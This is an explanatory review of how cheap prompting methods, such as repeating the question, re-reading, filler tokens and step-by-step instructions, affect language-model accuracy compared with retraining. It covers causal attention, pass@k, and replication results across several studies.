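# How much capability cheap prompting draws out of deployed language models, compared with training

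## What does a prompt change in a language model, and what does training change?

A large language model continues a text by computing how likely each possible next word is, adding one, and repeating the process. Chatbots and coding assistants work this way. Someone who wants better answers from a model can train it further, which changes the model, or prompt it differently, which changes only the text it receives. Training a capable model occupies a large cluster of processors for weeks, while rewording a question takes seconds. Some slight changes to a prompt, such as stating the question twice, can still raise a model's test scores noticeably.

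### From a prompt to an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the text and the model computes new probabilities, in which "the" is the most likely at 0.77. The model answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be a very likely token, and once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" should follow.

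Write x for the prompt and y for the answer, a string of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The probability of the whole answer, given the prompt, is then a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far, so an early token can affect all the later ones. Each factor also depends on the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions) that training sets. A prompt changes x, while training changes the weights and therefore the function p. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a new prompt alters the context and the activations, which are temporary values the network computes, but updates no weights. The effect of a prompt therefore lasts only as long as its text stays in the context, and the next user gets the same model. Users of a deployed model, meaning one that a company offers for use, usually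 control only part of x, because the company puts a system prompt with standing instructions before their text.

A tester can also write the beginning of the reply. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a reply into an opening c and a continuation y:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Normally the model generates both the opening of a reply, c, and the rest, y. In prefilling, the tester supplies c and the model generates only y, and the model's weights don't change. One test question is how many students a school has if 834 of them, or two-thirds, are music students (the answer is 1,251). The model studied gives a short answer if the reply opens with "Answer" and works through the problem at length if it opens with "Okay".

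### Causal attention

The network represents each token in its context as a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention builds this list using information from other tokens. Most current language models use causal attention, in which a token's list can include information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

When a language model processes "tennis balls" in the question "Roger had five tennis balls and lost two; how many are left?", it cannot yet use the words "how many". Its representation of "five tennis balls" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to ask for a number, a price or a colour. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar tennis-ball problem to explain that repeating the question might help because every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. With only one copy, the answer tokens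 can still draw on the full question, but the model encodes the earlier words without the later ones.

Han, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Question Tokens Deserve More Attention*, used GPT-4 to look for places in school-level maths problems where an earlier part depends on something stated later. They found at least one in about 93% of the problems, and roughly two per problem on average. A language model did the labelling, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that such dependencies are common in ordinary questions.

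### The stages of training

Most companies say little about how they train their models, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released the data for its Olmo 3 models along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the model family's development.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For Olmo, this was up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not yet been trained specifically to act as an assistant. The Olmo team put instructions and written-out reasoning into the middle stage to prepare the model for later training, so the base model had already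 seen worked solutions. That matters for any claim about what a base model can do "by itself".

Everything after this point is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples, where x is the prompt and y is the response. The Olmo team then applied preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last and doesn't need example answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the common version for mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem several times, and a checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.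 To raise the average reward, the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely and unrewarded ones less likely.

The Olmo team made several finished models from one base model. The Instruct models give short, direct replies. The Think models are reasoning models, which means they were post-trained to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, even when the user doesn't ask for it. RL-Zero skips fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so it helps isolate what reinforcement learning adds.

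Training costs far more than rewording a question, even when it only extends earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Think model, with 32 billion weights, took about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. They later continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors, which comes to roughly $226,000 at the same price, a small part of the total.

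### Why reading is quicker than writing

Running a trained model has a cost too, and it depends heavily on whether the extra text goes into the prompt or into the reply. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, separate two phases. The model first processes the prompt, and since all of its tokens are known at the start, the hardware can handle them in parallel. It then writes the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. (Engineers call the first phase "prefill", an unlucky overlap with prefilling a reply, which is something else.)

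Memory traffic limits how fast a language model can write. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that to produce a single token, the processor must load all of the model's weights from memory, together with the stored results for the earlier text. It then does relatively little arithmetic with them. Processing a prompt requires a similar amount of loading, but the hardware spreads it over all the prompt's tokens, so the model can read 500 tokens in about one pass over the weights, while writing 500 tokens takes 500 passes. *DistServe* (2024) reports that for a model with 13 billion weights, a prompt of 512 tokens is nearly enough to keep a data-centre chip's arithmetic units fully busy.

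The attention computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, since each token draws on all the earlier ones. *PARTREP* (2026), which proposes repeating only selected words, points out that a full second copy of the prompt doubles the memory needed for stored context and quadruples the attention computation. This hardly matters for a question of a few sentences, because attention is then a small share of the total computation, but it may make repeating the whole prompt impractical when the prompt contains a book.

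### How to count a better answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way of checking the answers, and accuracy is the share of problems a model gets right. Differences in accuracy are best given in percentage points, because relative gains can sound much larger. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. Codex solved 28.8% of them on one attempt, and a version with additional fine-tuning solved 37.7%, a gain of 8.9 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms.

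Because sampling is random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen and colleagues give three example problems, which Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in a single attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 84% for the second problem and 5% for the third. With a hundred attempts, the chance for the third problem rises to 39%. Across the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

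In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n = 200 answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the 200 include no correct one. Averaging over all the problems gives the benchmark score.

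A user gets less than a high pass@k suggests, because someone still has to recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. The fine-tuned Codex produced at least one correct program within a hundred attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers could submit only one of the hundred, and chose the one with the highest average probability per token, the figure dropped to 44.5%. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues point out, faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right number by luck, and more attempts make this more likely, so they checked some of the successful solutions by hand.

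### Cheap methods, and the question they raise

Here, a prompting method is cheap if it leaves the model's weights unchanged, needs no labelled data (problems with known answers) and adds little computation per question. Putting solved examples into the prompt is popular, but it doesn't qualify because it needs labelled data. The remaining methods fall into two families, which Xu and colleagues and Han and colleagues distinguish in similar terms.

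Some prompting methods change how the model processes the question. The simplest is prompt repetition, which includes the question or the whole prompt two or more times. The model processes the extra tokens in parallel before it starts replying, so the user should barely notice any delay. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven commercial models in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* and found that it did not increase reply length or waiting time, except when Anthropic's models received very long requests.

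Other methods act on what the model writes before its answer. The best known is the instruction "Let's think step by step." If z stands for the reasoning and a for the final answer, then

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

with the sum running over every chain of reasoning the model might write. The instruction makes useful chains more likely, and the answer can then draw on them. Prefilling belongs in this family as well, since a fixed opening steers the text that follows. So, in terms of cost, does asking the model to restate the question before it answers. Han and colleagues class that as an aid to understanding the question, but the model has to write the restatement out token by token.

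*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the training cost of chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning, at zero and its running cost at about ten times that of a direct answer. That is still cheap for a person with one hard question or a tester with a few hundred, but not for a company that serves millions of users.

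One way to compare prompting with training is Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a score as much as the prompt does. Another is to compare a prompted copy of a base model with a copy trained with reinforcement learning. If the two copies score about the same, the prompt and the training may both have made reliable something the model could already do, which *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls elicitation. The training may also have created a capability that was previously out of the model's practical reach, and similar scores alone don't show which happened.

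## How much does reading the question twice improve the answers?

The benefit of repeating the question depends on the task and on whether the model can reason in writing before it answers. On one task designed to suit the method, accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. On ordinary benchmarks, the gain is usually a few percentage points when the model answers at once and close to zero when it reasons first. Some researchers have found no gain, and their experiments help to show where the gains in other studies come from.

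### What the second copy adds

With causal attention, each token in a question can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If the question is repeated, each token in the second copy can also draw on the entire first copy, so its representation can reflect how the question ends. The representations in the first copy don't change, and the answer can draw on both copies.

Leviathan and colleagues built a task that depends heavily on this. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks, "What's the 25th name?"

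With a single copy of the prompt, the model processes "Paul Sanchez" before it reaches the question. It could in principle work out the name's position from the 24 names before it, but it doesn't yet know that the question is about position. The question might instead be how many people are called Dennis. When the model reaches "25th", it has to find the right name using whatever information about position the names' representations already contain. It has to do this immediately, because it isn't writing out a count.

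When the question appears twice, the second copy of the list comes after the first request for the 25th name. As the network processes "Paul Sanchez" again, it can combine the name's position with the request and mark the name as the one to report. It then only has to retrieve that name when it produces the first token of the answer.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% of these questions right with one copy and 97.33% with two. Three copies often did much better than two, both here and on a similar task of finding the name between two others. Leviathan and colleagues measured only the answers, so it is plausible that the network singles out the right name, but they did not observe that step directly.

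Labelling tasks give a more direct test, because the model has to classify every word and the right label often depends on what follows. "Washington", for example, may be a person or part of a newspaper's name. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports results for Gemma-7B on four such datasets. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 73.5 with the text given once, 81.7 with one repeat, 82.8 with two and 82.8 with four. The first repeat accounted for 8.2 points of the 9.3-point gain, and it is enough to let the model use the words after each word when labelling it.

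### Re-reading in 2023

Xu and colleagues tested re-reading, which they called RE2, on models from 2023. Their prompt gives the question, then the words "Read the question again:", then the question once more. An instruction to think step by step can follow.

The 112 reported experiments are single runs on 14 datasets, one of which pools two of the others. Each dataset was tested with two models and four prompts, which gives 56 comparisons with and without the second reading. The older model, OpenAI's davinci-003, improved in 27 of its 28 comparisons. On GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school-level word problems, its score rose from 19.48% to 24.79% when it answered directly and from 58.98% to 61.64% with chain of thought.

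ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) improved in only 20 of 28 comparisons. Without an instruction to reason, the second reading lowered its score by 4.33 points on the algebra questions of AQuA, 2.22 on the harder half of the science benchmark ARC, and about a point on three sets of simple arithmetic problems. Xu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT was trained on these datasets along with worked solutions. It often wrote out its reasoning unasked and scored higher that way than when told to think step by step, so any additional instruction may have disrupted a learned pattern.

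The wording mattered too. With chain of thought, ChatGPT scored 78.77% on GSM8K with one reading, 79.38% when the question appeared twice, and 80.59% with the "Read the question again" line. The bare repeat added about eight correct answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The method doesn't require a model trained to follow instructions. Rereading raised the chain-of-thought score of Llama-2-70B, a base model, from 49.73% to 56.71% on the same benchmark.

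Accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then fell. To find out why, Xu and colleagues measured the probability Llama 2 assigned to the correct solution and to another copy of the question. Another copy became more probable with each repetition, because a base model continues text, and text that has already repeated several times is likely to repeat again. The correct solution generally became less probable beyond the second reading.

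### Seven commercial models in 2025

Leviathan and colleagues dropped the linking sentence and sent the whole prompt twice, including the answer-format instructions. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in February and March 2025. When they asked the models not to reason, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none.

They counted a win or loss only if it passed McNemar's test, which ignores every question that both prompts get right or both get wrong. If the second copy corrects b answers and spoils c others, the test computes

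(b − c)² / (b + c)

and asks how often a value this large would arise if corrections and spoiled answers were equally likely. With 40 corrected and 25 spoiled, for example, the result is 3.46, which chance would reach about 6% of the time. That counts as a win under the threshold Leviathan and colleagues chose, p < 0.1, but not under the more usual p < 0.05. The lenient threshold makes any single win less certain. It can't explain the overall pattern, since with no real effect one would expect about seven significant results in 70, split evenly between wins and losses.

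The choice of tests is a bigger reservation. Of the 70 comparisons, 14 use the two name tasks, which Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the method's usefulness. Another 21 use multiple-choice questions with the answer options placed before the question, an order few people would choose. Even if repetition won all 35 of these, it must still have won at least 12 of the other 35, which use standard benchmarks in their normal form.

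Putting the answer options before the question helps test the mechanism. One question asks which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound, and the first option is "oxygen and nitrogen in air". If the options come first, the model processes this phrase before it has seen the question, and a second copy of the prompt lets it process the phrase again with the question in context. A second copy has less to add when the question comes first, because the model can already use the question when it processes the options. Repetition should therefore help more when the options come first, and Leviathan and colleagues found that it did. Anyone who writes options-first prompts could presumably get part of the benefit without repeating the prompt, by moving the question to the front.

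They also checked whether a longer prompt helps by itself. In place of the second copy they added full stops until the prompt was equally long, along with a note telling the model to ignore them. Accuracy did not improve. (Whether such filler helps when a model has no room to reason in writing is the subject of the next section.)

Once they encouraged the models to think step by step, the advantage almost disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 comparisons without a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 28. The advantage probably shrank because written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which gives the model a second copy. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often learn to do this during reinforcement learning. Repeating the prompt supplies the second copy while the model is reading, which is faster than generating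 text.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found the same contrast in Qwen2.5-32B, a model from another developer, Alibaba. They gave the model each question once or twice, and either told it to answer directly or used the benchmark's default prompt, which leaves it free to reason.

| Benchmark | Direct, once | Direct, twice | Free to reason, once | Free to reason, twice |
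|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 93.80 | 95.40 | 95.80 | 96.60 |
| GSM8K | 39.80 | 47.31 | 95.60 | 95.68 |
| MATH-500 | 40.00 | 44.40 | 80.20 | 81.60 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.46 | 22.18 | 48.36 | 49.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.67 | 57.88 | 68.78 | 69.14 |
| Average | 50.35 | 53.43 | 77.75 | 78.41 |

On GSM8K, repeating the question raised a model's score by 7.5 points when it had to answer directly, while letting it reason raised the score by 56. When the model could reason, repeating the question added 0.08 points, or one more problem solved.

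### When only the question is repeated

*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found no reliable gain from repeating the question. The researchers tested five models on 500 questions from each of three question-answering datasets, stating the question one, three or five times in the prompt. The largest improvement was six points, for the small model Llama 3.1 on one dataset, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Leviathan and colleagues also tested two of the five models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

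Part of the explanation is that, in their main set-up, they repeated only the question. The prompt contains a passage that holds the answer, followed by one or more copies of the question. The model processes the passage once, before it reaches any copy of the question, so extra copies don't change how it represents the passage. This is like giving the list of 50 names once and then asking for the 25th name three times.

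That can't be the whole explanation, because Shaier and colleagues also tried placing the question both before and after the passage, so the model could use the question while processing the passage. GPT-4o-mini then scored 56% instead of 58% on HotPotQA and 69% instead of 68% on Natural Questions. They also tested the questions without a passage. Averaged over the five models and three datasets, accuracy went from 39.6% with one copy of the question to 40.5% with five.

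The kind of task probably matters more. Without the passage, the model has to recall a fact, and rereading the question can't supply one that its weights don't contain. With the passage, the model mostly has to locate a phrase, and it can already attend to every word as it answers. On SQuAD, the easiest of the three datasets, the models scored between 90% and 99% with one copy of the question, which left little room for improvement. Shaier and colleagues also counted a reply as correct if it contained the right phrase anywhere.

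The experiment also cannot rule out a small benefit. At an accuracy of about 50%, two independent samples of 500 questions typically differ by about three percentage points by chance, so a single comparison could not distinguish a true gain of one or two points from noise.

### Documents in the wrong order

When a question needs facts from several documents, their order also matters. Suppose someone asks where the director of a certain film was born. One document names the director and another gives that person's birthplace. If the birthplace comes first, the model processes it before the document that connects this person with the film.

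*Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) found that accuracy on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions take two to four reasoning steps, depended significantly on the order of the relevant documents. It calls this the misordered context problem. Sorting the documents would require knowing in advance which ones matter and how they connect, so the paper proposes repeating the whole set.

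If a question needs m documents, repeating the whole set m times guarantees a usable order, because the model can take the first document it needs from the first copy, the second from the second copy, and so on. Two copies are enough for the film director example. Document order may also explain why Shaier and colleagues saw so little improvement on HotPotQA, where questions require facts from more than one place, since repeating the question doesn't change the order of the passages. However, repeating long documents uses many more tokens.

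### Having the model restate the question

A prompt can also ask the model to do the second reading in its reply. Han and colleagues call their version step-by-step reading, or SSR. The simplest form is the instruction "Let's read the question step by step." A longer form, SSR++, also tells the model to reread each sentence in light of later ones and to refer to these steps when it answers.

To check whether late information causes trouble, they added corrections to GSM8K problems. In one problem, Carmen needs 15 minutes to finish a crossword, and a note then reads "Revise: 10 minutes". Accuracy fell as the number of corrections rose from one to three. The test is somewhat unnatural, and it also makes the problems harder in other ways, since the model has to discard numbers as well as connect them.

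On the unaltered GSM8K problems, a plain prompt scored 92.60%, "Let's think step by step" 94.91% and SSR++ 96.66%. On AQuA the three scores were 71.15%, 73.91% and 76.28%. Han and colleagues sorted the GSM8K errors by type and found that SSR++ produced 21 fewer misreadings of the question, 9 fewer calculation errors and 8 fewer missing steps than step-by-step prompting. This is consistent with the prompt improving comprehension. But the model also writes out its reading of the question, which adds reasoning to the reply, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

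Rephrase and Respond, a method from 2023, has the model rephrase and expand the question before answering. In Han and colleagues' comparison, it scored 94.58% on GSM8K and 73.12% on AQuA, about two points above the plain prompt but no better than asking for step-by-step reasoning. EchoPrompt, which has the model repeat the question before answering, scored only 85.00% on GSM8K, well below the plain prompt. Han and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they note that their results can differ from the original papers' because of their system prompt and how they took a majority vote over several answers.

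Rephrasing a question, unlike copying it, can change its meaning. Shaier and colleagues had each model paraphrase the question and added the paraphrases to the prompt. With five versions of the question instead of one, GPT-4o-mini lost two points on HotPotQA and DeepSeek-V3 lost four on Natural Questions. None of these changes was statistically significant either, but they give no reason to prefer a paraphrase to an exact copy.

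### How far the comparison with human readers holds

Xu and colleagues were inspired by how people often re-read a question to understand it better. They cite educational research on repeated reading, including a study of second-grade pupils. But people and language models need a second reading for different reasons.

A language model can't revise its representations of a question's early words after it reads the later ones. When a word problem ends with "how many are left?", a person can go back and reconsider the numbers at the beginning. The model can only build new representations of them, either from a second copy of the question in the prompt or from words it writes itself. People also reread because they have forgotten something, skipped a word or let their attention wander, but a model answering a short question has little trouble of this kind, because every token of the question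 remains available while it writes.

Someone who heard the list of 50 names read aloud and was then asked for the 25th would fail too, and would ask to hear the names again. With the list on paper, the same person would go back and count. A model that has to answer at once has the list in its context but can't go through it again unless the prompt includes a second copy.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues lets us estimate how much of a gain comes from the one-way reading. They used models that accept images, where the prompt is normally a picture followed by a question. One version gave the picture twice and then the question twice, while another gave the picture and question together and then repeated the pair. The content and length are the same, so any benefit from seeing everything twice should appear in both versions, but the second also lets the model use the question when it processes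 the picture again. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the first column, with the picture once and the question twice, is the baseline.

| Model | Picture, question, question | Picture, picture, question, question | Picture, question, picture, question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.76 | 68.60 | 69.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.73 | 56.18 | 56.64 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 67.90 | 68.48 | 68.79 |

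The last column is between 0.9 and 1.0 points above the first for every model. For Qwen, the order accounts for all of that gain, because a second picture placed before the question didn't help. For Gemma it accounts for about half, and for MiniCPM about a third. The differences are small, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that the limit human readers don't have explains a substantial part of the benefit, though not all of it in some models.

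Zhang and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly. On the 447 puzzles of the LogicVista benchmark, Qwen scored 56.82% when only the question was repeated and 59.28% when the picture was repeated too. When they blocked the second picture from drawing on anything before it, the score fell to 55.93%, erasing the gain. The model wasn't trained with such a block, so the block may have lowered the score somewhat for unrelated reasons.

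The order in which a model reads a second copy of a picture seems hardly to matter, as long as the model processes the whole picture again. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested reversed second copies on Winoground, a test of matching pictures to captions. Reversal raised accuracy from 0.403 to 0.410 in Qwen3-VL, which processes image tokens one way, and lowered it from 0.318 to 0.298 in Gemma-3, which processes them both ways within each image. The paper treats this as a successful prediction, because if one-way reading is the whole problem, reversal might help a little in one-way models and not at all in two-way models. But a randomly scrambled second copy performed about as well as either order in both models.

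Repeating the question may also help by increasing the weight the model gives it. Xu and colleagues found that when Llama 2 read the question twice, the share of its attention on the question while it wrote the answer rose from 0.32 to 0.40. Han and colleagues produced a similar shift without repetition by multiplying the attention weights on the question by 1.5 inside Llama 3.1-8B, which raised its AQuA score by about five points. Users of commercial models can't make that change, but the result shows that emphasis alone can improve answers, at least in a small model.

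### Replications on newer models

Independent checks have been less favourable than the original papers. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* retested RE2, Rephrase and Respond, chain-of-thought prompting and other methods on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and found that the reported gains did not replicate reliably.

The largest recent test of plain repetition is in *ReasonLab*, by three IBM researchers (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026). It compared eight prompting methods on ten multiple-choice datasets, using the same questions and answer extraction for every method. On eight Llama, Mistral and Granite models that ran without a reasoning mode, the direct prompt averaged 48.27% and the repeated prompt 47.12%. On four open models that reason by default, the direct prompt averaged 70.84% and the repeated prompt 70.45%.

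The paper's text describes the first of these differences as not significant, but its results table gives a p-value of 0.017, which would make repetition slightly but significantly harmful. The median loss was 0.4 points, so a few larger losses pull the average down. Each combination of model and dataset counts equally, although one dataset has 30 questions and another has 779.

Several differences could explain why Leviathan and colleagues saw gains and Preet and colleagues at IBM did not. The two studies had no models in common. Preet and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, where Leviathan and colleagues had found smaller improvements unless the options came first. They also describe their method as the direct prompt "repeated multiple times", without giving a number, so they may have gone past the third reading, after which Xu and colleagues had found that accuracy falls.

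The effect of repetition may also depend on a model's training. Zhang and colleagues repeated the picture and question for LLaVA-OneVision, which had not been trained on prompts in this arrangement, and its average score dropped from 48.46 to 47.69. They then trained one version of the model on repeated prompts and another on ordinary ones, using the same examples and number of steps. Tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on, the version trained on repeated prompts scored 49.66 and the other scored 49.01. A model may therefore have to learn to use a repeated prompt before it benefits from one, and models from different developers may differ in how much they have learned to do this in training.

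The most positive results from 2026 come from questions about pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating both the picture and the question raised scores across 12 benchmarks from 70.9 to 72.6 for GPT-5.4 mini, from 84.1 to 85.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 68.3 to 69.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All three gains were statistically significant, even though the models were free to reason. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the gain stayed between 2.2 and 2.9 points from the low to the very high setting. Apparently, a second look at a picture still helps when written reasoning has made a second reading of text unnecessary. The model can restate a question in words, but its representation of the picture is still the one it built before it reached the question. However, Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, and repeating only the question added just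 0.3 points on average in the open models they tried.

Neither they nor Preet and colleagues ran the name-list test or compared putting the question before the options with putting it after them, the two settings where Leviathan and colleagues found the largest gains. For text alone, the evidence for those gains still comes from models that were available in early 2025.

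## Do repeats and filler text help a model that must answer at once?

Some recent models get more maths problems right when the question is repeated or followed by unrelated text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 6 percentage points on competition problems and up to 14 on arithmetic without writing out any reasoning, though letting it reason helps far more.

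### How empty text can add computation

A language model represents each token in its context as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer uses what the layers below have computed for that token and for earlier ones. DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight Chinese model, has about 60 layers. If someone puts 100 dots between the question and the answer, the model runs all its layers at 100 more positions. The dots carry no information, but they come after the question, so the model can use their positions to work on it, for example by recalling a fact or evaluating one bracket of an expression. It can then use the results in its answer through attention.

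The extra work all happens in parallel. Each layer can use only results from the layers below, so the longest chain of steps that depend on one another stays at 60, however many dots there are. Written reasoning escapes this limit because the model chooses a token at the top of the stack and then reads it back in at the bottom. For a model with L layers and m extra tokens:

- with filler, the longest chain is L steps
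- with written reasoning, the longest chain is up to about (m + 1) × L steps

A 60-layer model can therefore run a chain of about 6,000 steps when it writes a hundred tokens of reasoning, but only 60 when it writes a hundred dots.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a model with a fixed number of layers and enough filler can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the length of the input. According to standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes some tasks that need many steps in order, such as checking whether a path connects two points in a large network, but a long enough chain of thought can solve them. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that numerical precision and depth affect such results,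 while most other details of the design do not. The proofs concern what some setting of the weights could do, so they don't establish whether any trained model has learned to use filler.

### Early failures, and a small model that learned

The first tests suggested that models had not learned to use filler text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises two sets of experiments from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler than with an immediate answer on common question-answering and maths benchmarks. To find out whether the models' design prevented them from using filler, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a tiny model, with 34 million weights and four layers, on a puzzle that suits parallel computation.

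The puzzle is to decide whether a list of short digit strings contains any three whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible sets of three, too many for the small network to check at once. With filler, the network can add one pair of strings at each dot, and the next layer can check whether a third string completes any of the pairs. On lists of 12, the model reached 100% accuracy with filler. The version without filler reached 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps.

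Learning to use filler took special training data. Half of the examples had to spell out the sums of pairs in a form that the network could compute in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on filler, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. Worked solutions in which each step depended on the last didn't help either. Ordinary text contains mostly this step-by-step reasoning, so they concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected adding whole numbers to be too simple to show an effect in large models.

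### Greenblatt's experiments

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried again with newer models and found some of the largest gains in whole-number arithmetic. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, used two datasets. One has 3,000 computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

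where // means division rounded down. (The answer is 2,034.) The other has 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle schools, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. One asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Greenblatt assembled this set because Opus 4.5 could answer 80–90% of the problems in better-known collections without reasoning, regardless of their difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised them.

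Before each test question, Greenblatt gave the model ten others from the same dataset with their answers but no working, then instructed it to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, he also prefilled the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning, so the plain prompt's score is a baseline for answering at once. The solved examples are labelled data, but they can't explain the gains from repeats or filler because the plain prompt contains them too.

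On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two, 59.9% with five and 60.4% with ten. Using up to 40 copies brought no further gain. Counting to 100 after the problem worked almost as well, at 58.7%, but counting to 1,000 gave only 55.5%. On the competition problems, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.2% with five copies and to 51.0% with counting to 300.

Greenblatt then ran a shorter comparison on more models. The arithmetic scores below seem to come from a subset of 600 problems, so the figures for Opus 4.5 differ slightly from those above.

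| Model | Arithmetic, plain | Arithmetic, ten copies | Arithmetic, filler to 100 | Competition, plain | Competition, five copies | Competition, filler to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 | 46.1–47.1 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
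| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |

GPT-4o gained nothing, and DeepSeek-V3 gained at most two points. GPT-5.1, which isn't in the table, did slightly worse on arithmetic with ten copies of the question. Repeats were generally the safer choice, especially for weaker models, while the strongest Anthropic models gained about equally from repeats and filler. A string of numbers after the question, like a second copy, gives the model extra positions that can attend to the whole question. The similar gains may mean that these positions account for most of the benefit Opus 4.5 gets from a second copy.

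The scoring method may have caused Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler. Users can't switch off this model's reasoning, and Greenblatt counted every response that included reasoning as wrong. In Greenblatt's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Gemini models returned reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler or repeats than with others. On the competition problems, Gemini 3 Pro gained about seven points from filler.

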